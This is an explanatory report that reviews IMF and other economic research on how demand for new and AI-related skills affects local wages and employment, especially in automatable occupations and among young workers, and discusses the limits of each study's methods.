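Local conditions such as housing rules, schools and labour institutions made these gains larger or smaller. The method compares zones, and the results suggest that a zone with the typical rise in demand for new skills did better than an otherwise similar zone with no rise. They do not show that new skills raised national wages by 7.6 percent, because the comparison leaves out anything that affected all zones equally.

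The wage estimate is also surprisingly large compared with the pay premium in job advertisements. If one more job in every hundred asks for a new skill and pays 3.4 percent more as a result, average pay across the hundred jobs rises by only 0.034 percent. The local estimate is 2.3 percent, nearly 70 times as much, so the extra pay of people with new skills cannot directly account for it. Either new skills greatly benefit everyone else nearby, or S partly reflects a broader modernisation of the local economy.

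### Germany and the cross-country evidence

For Germany, Jaumotte and colleagues used social security records for 96 regions from 2019 to 2023, and predicted regional demand for new skills from earlier US job advertisements. They found that a one-percentage-point increase in the share of job advertisements that mentioned new skills raised average wages by 0.9 percent, but had no statistically significant effect on employment.

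The German study suggests that four years may be too short for employment to respond, and that Germany's labour market rules may slow the response. With only 96 regions, its estimates are also too imprecise to show which types of worker gained. The study supports the view that new skills raise local wages, though by less than in the United States, but it does not support the view that they create jobs.

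A third test covers many countries from 2000 to 2023 and uses the appearance of new tasks as a stand-in for new skills. An increase of one standard deviation in new tasks was associated with about 18 percent higher wages. This result deserves little weight for now because at least one entry in the note's table must be wrong. The table marks the estimate as highly significant, but what appears to be its standard error (a measure of uncertainty) is more than twice the estimate.

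### Why the middle gains least

In the US, managers, engineers and other high-skilled workers gained most, and low-skilled workers also gained. The effects on white-collar and blue-collar workers in the middle were smaller and not statistically significant. The note's results point towards job polarization, in which high-paid and low-paid work grows while the middle shrinks, but they do not show losses for workers in the middle.

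High-skilled workers gain directly because their jobs require the most new skills. Jaumotte and colleagues point to spending on local services as the source of low-skilled workers' gains. For example, an engineer who gets a raise eats out more often and hires a cleaner, and the restaurant takes on another cook. Clerks and machine operators miss out on both effects because fewer of their jobs require new skills and higher-paid workers don't spend their raises on services such as invoice processing.

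A clerk who gets a job requiring new skills may still benefit, even if clerks as a group do not. Koll and colleagues found that white-collar advertisements listing new skills offered about 4.6 percent more pay than others from the same firm and year, slightly above the premium for high-skilled work.

Georgieva presented the spending effect as good news at Davos in January. Bove quotes her as saying that people in enhanced jobs "spend more money in the local economy", which raises demand for low-skilled work. He adds that studies in San Francisco found 4.4 new local jobs for each new technology job. The local jobs included teachers and dentists as well as cooks and shop assistants, so extra local spending also creates better-paid work.

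The spending effect is plausible, but Jaumotte and colleagues did not measure spending. They describe the effect only as the likely reason for the low-skilled gains. They also mention another way low-skilled services can grow, known as the Baumol effect. When technology lets an industry produce much more with fewer people, as happened in farming and manufacturing, displaced workers move into services where productivity grows slowly. Extra jobs in cafés could then mean that better jobs have disappeared. Higher pay for low-skilled workers would point towards the spending explanation, because an influx of displaced workers would tend to hold their pay down.

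By October 2026 Georgieva sounded less pleased about these jobs. Kurtenbach reports that she said in Bangkok that "services don't pay a lot". Earlier that week, according to Fore (2026) in *IMF chief warns AI’s ‘slow-moving tsunami’ is coming*, she had doubted that any young person wanted to be a barista "as their professional future". These remarks are compatible with her earlier, more positive view, because demand for baristas can rise, and their pay with it, while the job remains a poor substitute for the office work a graduate expected.

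### Other technologies and moving populations

The shift-share instrument rules out purely local causes, but it cannot separate the effect of new skills from that of other changes in the same occupations. In California in 2013, employers sought new skills largely in computing and professional occupations. Places with many such workers may have prospered after 2013 because their industries were growing, regardless of which skills employers listed. *The Employment Impact of Emerging Digital Technologies* uses a similar design to study US commuting zones from 2012 to 2019. It finds that digital technologies raised employment overall, though the effects varied by technology. Some of what Jaumotte and colleagues attribute to new skills could be the effect of those technologies, including on workers who never needed a new skill.

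Jaumotte and colleagues report that their instruments passed the standard statistical tests, including one that checks whether the Californian and British data produce compatible results. That compatibility is only partly reassuring, because computing occupations were probably early adopters in both places, so both sets of data could be wrong in the same way.

Remote work is a smaller problem. Lightcast cannot reliably identify remote jobs, so an advertisement may count towards demand in Boston even if the person hired lives in Maine. The researchers argue that the instrument and their controls reduce this error.

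Jaumotte and colleagues estimate that the rise in demand for new skills increased employment by 4.3 percent but population by 5.3 percent. If both figures refer to the same decade-long change, as they appear to, the share of people in work fell slightly. For example, a zone with 100,000 people, 60,000 of them employed, would grow to 105,300 people with 62,580 employed, and the share in work would fall from 60 percent to 59.4 percent. The difference may be too small to be statistically meaningful, and some of the additional people could be children or retirees.

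The population figure suggests that many of the additional workers came from elsewhere. If an analyst leaves Cleveland for a job in Austin, employment rises in Austin and falls in Cleveland but does not change nationally. At Davos, Georgieva said that total employment "seems to slightly increase" because of new skills and the spending they bring. The US estimates show that employment grew in places where demand for new skills rose, but not how much of that growth was offset by losses elsewhere.

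## How demand for AI skills affects jobs that AI can automate

In US local labour markets, demand for new skills as a whole was associated with job growth, but demand for AI skills was not. In areas where employers began asking for AI skills, employment in automatable occupations (those with high exposure and low complementarity, such as clerical work) fell behind employment in the same occupations elsewhere. Jaumotte and colleagues estimate the gap at 3.6 percent after five years. Their data end in 2023, so the figure mostly reflects AI from before ChatGPT.

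### Which skills count as AI skills

Jaumotte and colleagues used ChatGPT 4.1-nano, a small OpenAI language model, to pick out the AI skills from their list of new skills. They told the model to leave out general software development and software only weakly linked to AI. The AI skills include developer skills, such as the machine-learning libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch, and user skills, such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

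That boundary is hard to draw, and Jaumotte and colleagues do not report checking the model's labels against human judgement. Koll and colleagues used a similar method, having ChatGPT extend the list of AI skills in Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the field. Their eight examples of new skills for managers include the charting programs Tableau and Power BI, Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, data science and Zoom. They describe many of the eight as AI-related, so their label must cover some fairly ordinary data and cloud software, and the note's list probably does too.

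AI skills appeared in fewer than 1 percent of US job advertisements before 2015 and in almost 5 percent by the first half of 2025. Of the 2024 advertisements that listed AI skills, about half listed only user skills, a quarter only developer skills and a quarter both. Denmark and the United States had the highest shares of advertisements listing AI skills among the six countries studied, while Brazil and South Africa were below 2 percent.

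### How the event study works

Jaumotte and colleagues use an event study, which lines up places by the year something happened to them and compares them with other places before and after. Here the event is the arrival of AI skills in local job advertisements, so year 0 might be 2015 in one commuting zone and 2019 in another. They follow employment from three years before the arrival to five years after, using the same household survey and Lightcast data as in their work on all new skills. Studying whole local markets also captures jobs lost at firms that fall behind rivals using AI, which a study of only the AI-using firms would miss.

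In simplified form, their equation is:

log(employment) = sum over k of (β<sub>k</sub> × ΔA<sub>k</sub>) + state effect + year effect + error

ΔA<sub>k</sub> is the change, k years ago, in the share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills. β<sub>5</sub> is the difference in employment five years after a one-percentage-point rise in that share. The state effects remove lasting differences between states, and the year effects remove changes that affect the whole country at once. The researchers run the equation separately for each occupation group.

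The comparison areas are those where AI skills have not arrived yet or never did. The traditional method, called two-way fixed effects, also uses areas where the skills arrived earlier. In an invented example, AI skills arrive in Boston in 2015, in Omaha in 2018 and never in a remote rural zone. Between 2018 and 2020, clerical employment falls by 5 percent in Boston, where the earlier arrival is still having an effect. It falls by 3 percent in Omaha and stays level in the rural zone. Omaha would seem to have gained 2 percent if compared with Boston, but comparing it with the rural zone correctly shows a 3 percent loss.

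The econometricians Clément de Chaisemartin and Xavier D'Haultfoeuille designed an estimator that makes only the second kind of comparison. It also allows for events that vary in size and happen more than once, which suits AI skills because demand for them rises by different amounts in different places and often in several waves.

The note's annex does not give the smallest rise in demand that counts as an arrival. The share of advertisements mentioning AI must change slightly almost everywhere every year, so the researchers had to decide which changes to ignore, and a different choice could alter which areas serve as comparisons. The annex also sometimes calls the areas "counties" and sometimes commuting zones. They are almost certainly commuting zones, since both the equation and the employment data use that unit.

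Each yearly estimate shows how much employment has changed since year 0, relative to the comparison areas. On the log scale, −0.05 means roughly 5 percent lower. The estimates for the three years before demand for AI skills arrived should be close to zero. If clerical employment was already falling relative to the comparison areas before employers asked for AI skills, something else was probably responsible.

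### Results for each group of occupations

The table shows the differences for each extra percentage point of demand for AI skills.

| Occupations | Employment compared with other areas |
|---|---|
| Automatable (high exposure, low complementarity) | Sustained fall, reaching 6.3 percent after five years |
| High exposure, high complementarity | No statistically significant difference |
| Low exposure | About 4 to 5 percent lower in years one and three, no significant difference in other years |
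| All occupations together | No gain |

New skills unrelated to AI, by contrast, went with significantly higher overall employment.

The 3.6 percent figure is the first result multiplied by the actual rise in demand. In automatable occupations, the share of job advertisements listing AI skills rose by 0.57 percentage points, and 6.3 × 0.57 = 3.6. The figure is therefore the predicted gap between an area with that rise and a similar area with none. In her January blog post, Georgieva described it as the gap between regions with high demand for AI skills and regions with less. That is a fair summary, although "high" suggests a more unusual region than the one in the calculation.

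Demand for AI skills rose by about 4 points across all job advertisements, but most of the increase happened in other occupations, such as software and data work. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply 6.3 by the overall rise to get a gap of 25 percent.

A gap of 3.6 percent also does not mean that anyone lost a job. Suppose two areas each start with 10,000 people in automatable occupations, and AI skills arrive in only one of them. If the other area grows to 10,500, the predicted figure for the AI area is about 10,120, so both have grown. If the other area shrinks to 9,500, the same 3.6 percent gap puts the AI area at about 9,160.

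Jaumotte and colleagues did not find that overall employment fell where AI skills were in high demand, although Bernama, the Malaysian news agency, reported that it had "often decreased" there. They also did not show that the overall effect is zero. Automatable occupations make up about 30 percent of employment, so a 3.6 percent shortfall in those occupations would lower total employment by only about 1.1 percent if nothing else changed. Noise in local employment data could easily hide an effect that small.

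The strangest result is that jobs also fell in low-exposure occupations. AI can do little of a roofer's or a dishwasher's work, so demand for AI skills should not reduce these jobs directly. Jaumotte and colleagues suggest that losses in other occupations may have spilled over, as when laid-off office workers eat out less. This is possible, but the fall appears in years one and three and not clearly in year two, which is an odd pattern for a spillover. Areas where demand for AI skills was rising may instead have had other problems in those years, which could also explain some of the gap in automatable occupations.

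### Wages

Demand for AI skills had no significant effect on average wages, but wages in occupations that AI can automate were modestly lower two to three years after the skills arrived. Jaumotte and colleagues give no figure for this fall and do not report that it lasted.

This pattern is what one would expect if employers needed fewer clerks, since weaker demand for a type of work should reduce both pay and employment. But average wages are a poor guide to what happened to individual workers. The household survey interviews different people each year, so it cannot be used to track clerks between jobs. If the lowest-paid clerks leave first, the average wage for clerks rises even if nobody gets a raise. This could hide part of a fall in pay and explain why the fall seems to fade while the employment gap continues.

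### Job advertisements from 2019 to 2023

Jaumotte and colleagues support the event study with an earlier IMF analysis of US job advertisements by Pizzinelli and colleagues. It asks whether employers advertised fewer automatable jobs in places where more firms used AI. A commuting zone scored one standard deviation higher on AI use if about 0.18 percentage points more of its firms had adopted AI, roughly the gap between Boston and Portland, Oregon. Compared with exposed jobs with high complementarity, automatable jobs in the higher-scoring zone had:

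- a share of advertisements that was 0.4 percentage points lower
- growth in advertisements that was 2.5 percent lower

These results are useful because they rest on firms' use of AI, whereas the event study relies on the skills firms ask for. However, the researchers estimated each zone's AI use from its industries instead of measuring it directly. They used a US Census Bureau survey to calculate the share of firms in each industry that used AI in 2016-18, then averaged those shares for each zone, weighted by its mix of industries in 2019. Boston scores higher than Portland because it has more firms in industries that use AI nationally. It would score higher even if its own firms used no more AI than Portland's.

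The analysis therefore partly compares places with different industries, over a period that includes the pandemic. Hotels, hospitals and software firms fared very differently between 2019 and 2023, and so did the places that depended on them. The results are also relative, so automatable jobs could lose ground simply because employers advertised for more managers and doctors, without advertising for fewer clerks.

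### Whether AI caused the gap

The event study assumes that, without AI skills, automatable employment would have followed the same path in both sets of areas. There is good reason to doubt this, because AI clusters in unusual places. Economic Policy's *AI adoption and jobs*, a journal summary of research on US commuting zones, lists Boston, Seattle and Silicon Valley, along with newer centres such as Boulder and Salt Lake City. These places tend to have expensive housing and offices, which gives employers a reason to move routine work elsewhere whether or not they use AI. The summary warns that such factors can affect both AI adoption and employment.

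The comparison areas may also become less suitable over time. Jaumotte and colleagues found that new skills now spread from California to many other states within a few months, which used to take a year or two, or longer. If AI skills spread in the same way, the areas still without them after five years are likely to be small and remote, and so a poor guide to what would have happened in Boston without them.

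For new skills in general, the researchers dealt with such problems by predicting local demand from earlier job advertisements in California and the United Kingdom. The annex describes no equivalent step for AI skills. The evidence for a causal effect is therefore weaker for the AI result than for the finding that new skills raise employment, although the AI result received more attention in headlines.

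The size of the gap is another reason for caution. A rise of 0.57 percentage points means about six more advertisements in every thousand, while a gap of 3.6 percent means 36 fewer jobs in every thousand. The few people hired through those advertisements are unlikely to have replaced so many clerks themselves. The advertisements are more probably a sign of wider changes at local firms. Some may be buying AI software, but others may be moving to cloud systems or outsourcing their paperwork.

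Two studies that dealt with the problem more directly also found job losses. Jaumotte and colleagues say their results resemble those of *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a working paper by the IMF economist Huang. In a revised version, Huang (2025) compared 722 commuting zones between 2010 and 2021. To remove the influence of local booms, Huang predicted each zone's AI use from its mix of industries in 1990 and from AI adoption in the European Union. In zones with AI exposure one standard deviation higher, the share of people in work ended up about 1 percentage point lower and wages 2.3 percent lower. The findings held when Huang left out data after 2019, so the pandemic cannot explain them.

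Bonfiglioli (2024) measured AI by the growth of AI-related professions and also found that AI reduced employment across commuting zones. Low-skilled and production workers did worst, while the highest-paid workers and those in science and engineering gained.

These studies make it more likely that AI caused at least part of the gap, but they do not confirm the 3.6 percent figure. Huang found that overall employment and pay fell, whereas Jaumotte and colleagues found no significant change in either. The losses Huang found were mainly in manufacturing, in low-skill services and among middle-skilled workers, groups that only partly overlap with the IMF's automatable occupations.

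### From local gaps to national job losses

Even if AI caused the whole gap, the United States would not necessarily have 3.6 percent fewer automatable jobs. Suppose an insurer moves 100 claims-processing jobs from Boston to a town where employers do not yet ask for AI skills. Boston loses 100 jobs and the town gains 100, so the gap between them widens by 200, but the national total does not change.

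Comparing places can also understate the national job loss. Programmers in Boston might write software that replaces clerks in a town where no employer advertised for AI skills. Clerical employment would then fall in both places, and the gap between them would not show the full loss. Huang raises a version of this problem, arguing that firms may well build AI in one local market and use it in another. The problem is most serious for developer skills, because a firm that hires people to build AI often sells it to customers elsewhere.

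The gap also leaves out nationwide effects. If AI makes firms more productive, prices may fall and incomes may rise, and people everywhere may spend more on restaurants and home repairs. This would create jobs in areas with and without AI skills.

Huang used a model of the US economy to estimate the national effect and found that it could be the opposite of the local one. The outcome depends on how much AI reduces firms' costs. If AI cuts costs by 27 percent, one more AI-using firm in every thousand raises the share of people in work by 0.14 percentage points and wages by about 1 percent. If the cut is much smaller, AI still displaces workers but raises incomes only slightly, and the share of people in work can fall by as much as 0.2 percentage points.

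The direction of these results is more believable than their size. In the same model, national output rises by at least 2.3 percent when one more firm in a thousand uses AI, which seems far too much. But the model shows that a local loss and a national gain can happen together, so multiplying 3.6 percent by the number of American clerks would not give a reliable count of lost jobs.

### Demand for AI skills and use of AI

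Job advertisements show which skills employers want to hire, not how much AI they use. An accounting firm might buy an AI product that reads invoices, train its existing staff in an afternoon and stop replacing clerks who leave. Its job advertisements would never mention AI skills, so it would appear not to use AI. Jaumotte and colleagues expect many firms to adopt AI through ready-made tools or outsourcing, without expanding their technical teams.

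Job advertisements can also overstate AI use. An employer may add "generative AI" because it sounds modern, and the new recruit may hardly use it. Random errors would only shrink the measured effect, but these errors probably aren't random, because large technology companies are more likely than small offices to name AI skills in their advertisements. It is safest to say, as the note does, that greater demand for AI skills is "linked to" lower employment in these occupations, and not that AI adoption cut jobs by 3.6 percent.

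### Why the finding mostly predates ChatGPT

The employment data run from 2013 to 2023, so the five-year estimate includes only areas where AI skills arrived by 2018. Areas where they arrived later contribute only to estimates for earlier years; an area where they arrived in 2020, for example, contributes only up to year three. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so even the areas where AI skills arrived in 2018 spent nearly four of their five years without it, and areas where they arrived in 2014 had completed all five years by 2019.

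The five-year result therefore mostly reflects older AI skills, such as building systems that predict sales or recognise images. The note's three examples of user skills are ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and the image generator DALL-E. None of these existed in 2018, so the 3.6 percent figure cannot reflect their effect on employment.

The evidence is mixed on whether the earlier kind of AI could have had such an effect. Acemoglu (2020) studied US job advertisements from 2010 to 2018 and found that workplaces more exposed to AI were hiring fewer people for non-AI jobs, but found no detectable effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. Effects confined to particular workplaces in 2018 may have grown large enough by 2023 to show up in local employment. However, Bonfiglioli's data, which end in 2020, already show job losses across commuting zones.

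Because of the timing problem, the effect of current AI could be larger or smaller than the finding suggests. Today's systems can do far more clerical work than those of 2018, which suggests larger losses. But they are also much easier to use, so some clerks may now gain from AI that once only specialists could operate. The event study cannot show which matters more.

It also cannot show what has happened to young people, because Jaumotte and colleagues did not report its results by age. They base their warning about entry-level work on the large share of young workers in automatable occupations and on other economists' studies of hiring and payrolls since ChatGPT's release.

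## What other studies find about AI and jobs

Jaumotte and colleagues found a 3.6 percent employment gap. Other economists have studied the years since ChatGPT's release, and several have looked at young and older workers separately. Most of these studies find that employers are hiring fewer people, especially beginners, for work that AI can do. None shows that AI has reduced a country's total employment.

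### Young workers in US payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) tracks employment after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, using records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest US provider of payroll software. Among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. The estimate excludes changes that affected a whole firm, so a company cutting jobs of every kind does not count as evidence about AI. A later version of the paper, which Lodefalk (2026) cites, reports a 16 percent decline.

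The latest revision has data up to June 2026 and uses a different measure. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) put the shortfall at 19 percent in their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement*. By the same measure, it was 15 percent a year earlier, so the shortfall has grown by 4 percentage points. Comparing the 19 percent with the original 13 percent would wrongly suggest a 6-point increase, because the measures differ.

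The 19 percent gap combines a fall in one group with growth in another. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. If each group started with 100 young workers, the first would now have 89 and the second 110, and 89 is 19 percent less than 110. So only about half of the gap is jobs lost, and the rest is growth that the exposed occupations missed.

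Older workers in the same occupations show no such gap. In customer service, for example, employment of older representatives held steady or kept growing while that of the youngest fell, according to SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute. Employment of young people fell mainly because firms hired fewer of them; few additional workers left or lost their jobs. Base pay has hardly changed.

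Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the kind of knowledge a job needs may explain the difference between age groups. Young people have lost ground in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, which a person can learn from textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers have gained in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. For example, a language model can reproduce the tax rules that a new accountant has learned, but an accountant with twenty years' experience also knows which clients tend to forget to report overseas income.

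The researchers call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. They also list several weaknesses:

- The gaps shrink when they take account of education, so part of the problem may lie in the job market for particular kinds of graduate.
- Some of the divergence began before people used generative AI widely.
- The gaps are larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, mainly because of differences in education, health care and public administration.
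- After they improved their data processing, the estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to the exact method.

The last point matters most for the original result because the 13 percent figure depended on that kind of adjustment. US government records still show broadly similar patterns by age and industry. Young people in exposed jobs have probably fallen behind across the country, though perhaps by less than 19 percent.

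### Hiring at firms that adopt generative AI

Payroll records show how exposed an occupation is to AI, but not whether the employer uses it. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) therefore identified firms that had deliberately adopted generative AI. Their data, from the workforce data company Revelio Labs, combine LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million US workers at more than 280,000 firms with almost 200 million job advertisements.

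They looked for firms advertising for a "GenAI integrator", someone hired to set up or run generative AI in the business. They searched job advertisements by keyword, then used a language model to check whether each match described such a job. By March 2025 they had found 10,433 adopting firms. These were 3.7 percent of the firms in the sample but accounted for about 16 percent of its employment, because they tended to be large.

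Junior employment at firms that adopted AI and at other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. In early 2023 it began to fall at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 percent lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at the adopters since 2015 and kept doing so.

Firms that adopt AI may differ in many other ways from firms that don't, so Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors inside each firm. In an invented example, junior jobs at an adopter fall by 5 percent while senior jobs grow by 4 percent, a difference of 9 points. At a non-adopter both grow by 2 percent, a difference of zero. Subtracting the second difference from the first leaves 9 points and removes the effect of anything that affected juniors and seniors at a firm equally, such as losing a big customer. This stricter comparison again gave an estimate of about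 9 percent.

Several details fit the idea that AI was replacing beginners' work. By early 2025, junior employment at firms that adopted AI had fallen by about 7 percent in highly exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. Tasks that AI can do also became less common in these firms' advertisements for junior jobs after 2023, with no similar change in those for senior jobs. As in the payroll study, junior employment fell because hiring slowed. Juniors at these firms became less likely to leave and slightly more likely to be promoted, but hiring fell by much more than departures did. Graduates of mid-ranking universities lost more than those from the most or least prestigious ones.

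The timing is odd, however, because few firms could have automated much junior work within months of ChatGPT's release. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut recruitment because they expected AI to do the work soon, but could not test this. Hiring might recover if firms had overestimated AI, but this looks less likely now that AI has improved so much since 2023.

They also lined firms up by the date of their first integrator advertisement. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters after the advertisement and was 8 percent lower after eight quarters, with no significant difference beforehand. This is better evidence than the simple before-and-after comparison because some of the 10,433 firms adopted AI long after early 2023. However, a firm may have started using AI well before or after its first advertisement.

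The method also misses "silent" adoption, such as when a paralegal uses a chatbot without the firm arranging it. Some supposed non-adopters therefore use AI too, which would tend to make the measured effect too small.

A 9 percent gap at adopting firms amounts to about 1.4 percent of all junior jobs in the sample (9 percent of 16 percent), if juniors are spread across firms in the same way as other workers and nothing changed at other firms. This is not an estimate for the whole country, because other firms may have hired the juniors whom adopters turned away, or may have lost business to adopters and cut jobs themselves.

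### Job advertisements in 84 countries

Studies of American workers cannot show whether the same thing is happening in other countries. Shu Yu of the World Bank and Xianguo Huang of AMRO, which monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia, compared 84 countries using 555 million job advertisements from early 2021 to mid-2025. (A different Huang studied US commuting zones for the IMF.) The advertisements came from Lightcast, which also supplied the IMF's January study, so both studies miss some of the same jobs, such as those that employers fill by word of mouth.

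In AMRO's *Who Takes the Hit?* (2026), Yu and Huang ranked occupations by how easily AI could replace the worker and compared job advertisements for the upper and lower halves before and after ChatGPT's release. In high-income countries, advertisements for the more replaceable occupations fell by an average of 5.8 percent relative to the others, and the effect grew over time. Yu and Huang controlled for each occupation's general exposure to generative AI and its sensitivity to interest rates, so their estimate comes closer than most to measuring the effect on automatable occupations in the IMF's sense, those that are both exposed to AI and at high risk of replacement.

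In middle- and low-income countries the effect was much smaller and not statistically significant. Among countries with similar income per person, displacement was larger where generative AI use, schooling and English proficiency were higher, and where the economy specialised in trading digital services. For example, a call centre in Manila that serves American customers is more exposed to AI than a local repair shop. Slow adoption may therefore have protected poor countries, in which case the protection will not last.

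### The IMF's Asia-Pacific study

In October 2026, the IMF published a study of about 40 million online job advertisements from 19 economies as part of its regional outlook for Asia and the Pacific. Webindia123's *AI reshapes labour demand across Asia* (2026) reports that after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employers' demand for workers fell by nearly 10 percent in occupations more exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones.

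*IMF 아시아 AI 일자리 보고서* (Lee, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains that the IMF economists compared advertisements in the same country, industry and month, and allowed for how easily people can do each job from home. Demand for the two groups of occupations moved almost together before ChatGPT and separated clearly in 2024-25. The measure of exposure came from earlier work by Pizzinelli and colleagues, so the 10 percent covers jobs that AI might assist as well as those it might take over. This is one reason not to compare it directly with Yu and Huang's 5.8 percent.

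The decline has since levelled off. According to Lee, it appeared when AI systems could complete tasks that take a person about an hour, and it got no worse as they progressed to tasks that take a day. China Daily's *Asia-Pacific urged to ready workers for AI* (2026) reports that Krishna Srinivasan, director of the IMF's Asia and Pacific department, said this suggested that "AI is reshaping work more than eliminating it".

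Lee is optimistic partly because of new kinds of work. Employers increasingly ask for skills such as building AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, or connecting a language model to a company's documents. About 6 percent of Asian firms ask for AI skills in their job advertisements, and demand for workers has grown faster at those firms than at others, even in occupations highly exposed to AI. But this may be because successful firms are more likely both to hire and to buy AI. Lee also notes that, according to the IMF, the fall in demand for exposed occupations has so far outweighed the new opportunities.

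Employment can keep falling after demand for new workers has stabilized. Suppose a company has 1,000 clerks, a tenth of whom leave every year, and it normally hires 100 replacements. If it cuts hiring to 90 a year, it will have 990 clerks after one year, about 959 after five years, and eventually 900. Its job advertisements would fall once and then stay level, while the number of clerks kept falling for years. Lee reports that the IMF expects the effects to build up slowly for this reason.

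The study also found no visible shift towards jobs less exposed to AI, and only about 5 percent of workers change occupation in a year. The levelling-off is therefore less reassuring for people who trained for exposed work and cannot find it.

In South Korea, AI may be reducing jobs for young people in particular. Lee cites a Bank of Korea analysis in which jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 fell by 211,000 between July 2022 and July 2025, with 98.6 percent of the loss in industries highly exposed to AI. Over the same period, jobs held by people in their fifties rose by 209,000. Some of the fall in youth jobs would have happened anyway because South Korea's young population is shrinking, and Lee reports that Korean experts disagree about how much AI contributed.

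### Missing white-collar jobs in the United States

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that there were about 31.9 million such jobs, against 33.4 million if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend. The researchers wrote that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" and that firms never hired them.

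The 1.5 million figure measures how far employment is below a trend line, and few of those jobs ever existed. The actual fall since April 2023 was about 700,000. The estimate depends heavily on the trend. The shortfall is about 4.5 percent of the expected total, which is what would result if growth had been only two-thirds of a percentage point a year slower since 2019. Many things could slow an industry's growth by that much. Irwin and Brown report that the researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes alongside AI.

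According to the report, in industries where AI use is widespread, the share of job advertisements that were for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021-26 average in the year to June 2026. Across the broader economy, that share had barely changed. This agrees with the studies of payrolls and online CVs, although the average includes 2021 and 2022, when firms were recruiting unusually fast.

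### Studies that find little or no loss

Researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab have been checking whether the whole US labour market is changing unusually fast by measuring how far the mix of occupations has shifted since ChatGPT's release. For example, if 10 percent of workers were clerks and 5 percent were nurses, and AI began replacing clerks on a large scale, those shares might become 7 and 8 percent within a few years. In October 2025, after 33 months of data, they found no such upheaval. Their Brookings article, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, says that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the occupations most at risk, and that the data showed "the opposite".

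Later updates reached similar conclusions. Early in 2026, the Budget Lab concluded that the data showed stability and "not major disruption at an economy-wide level" (Fortune, 2026). Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* summarises a further update, which found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment. Occupations were shifting a little faster than they did after earlier technologies arrived, but the change was broadly similar to those that came with computers in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s.

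The Budget Lab's results and the payroll study can both be right. If a bank stops hiring 23-year-old customer service staff and keeps more of its 45-year-olds, the share of people in customer service stays the same. The occupational mix is a good test for mass displacement, but it may not show a change in who gets hired within an occupation.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in late 2023 and 2024, covering 11 exposed occupations and 7,000 workplaces, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers did not, and found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations. Their estimates rule out average effects larger than about 1 percent. Users saved only about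 3 percent of their working time, and little of that gain led to higher pay.

This is strong evidence that early chatbots did not quickly transform work for people who already had jobs. It is weaker evidence about graduates looking for a first job, because people who haven't been hired have no earnings or hours to compare. It also doesn't show the effects of the far more capable systems of 2026.

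In *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025) studied French firms between 2018 and 2020 and found that those adopting AI increased both employment and sales. Using AI for digital security was associated with more jobs, but using it for administrative processes was associated with slightly fewer.

US research on the 2010s has found similar results. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe a 2024 study by Babina and colleagues in which firms that invested in AI grew faster in sales and employment. They also describe work by Hampole and colleagues, who found that AI reduced demand for the most exposed work between 2010 and 2023, but that the firms became more productive and hired people for other work, so total staff numbers changed little.

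Growth at firms that adopt AI doesn't show what happens elsewhere, because rivals that are slower to adopt it may lose customers to them and lay people off. Regional studies, like the IMF's in January, also count the losses at nearby rivals, which may partly explain why firm studies from before ChatGPT tend to report more positive results.

### Interest rates, overhiring and remote work

AI's effect on hiring is hard to separate from other economic changes that happened around the same time. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and technology companies were starting to regret how many people they had hired during the pandemic. Lodefalk describes a widely shared chart in which US share prices rise by more than 70 percent after November 2022 while job openings fall by more than 30 percent. Many people blamed AI for the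 fall in openings, but higher interest rates would also make firms hire less.

Researchers have tested whether higher interest rates, rather than AI, explain weaker junior employment. The payroll gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for each group's exposure to rate rises, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that junior employment reacts more strongly at firms that adopt AI when a central bank's decision surprises the markets. Large firms, which adopt AI more often, are also generally less sensitive to interest rates. Higher rates probably reduced hiring overall, but they do not easily explain why firms would turn away 23-year-olds and keep recruiting experienced people for the same work.

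Pandemic-era overhiring is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) lists its correction, along with streamlining and automation, as a cause of the fall in core white-collar sectors such as finance and information. It dates the start of that fall to late 2022, too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that by November 2022, young workers in jobs exposed to AI had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others. They have since fallen well below it, which a correction alone would not predict.

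Remote work spread through many of the same office occupations just before generative AI did. It may make beginners less attractive to employers, because managers who rarely see new recruits find it harder to train them. The payroll gap persists when the researchers adjust for remote work, and the IMF economists made a similar adjustment in Asia. These adjustments use estimates of which jobs people can do from home, so they may not remove the whole effect of remote work.

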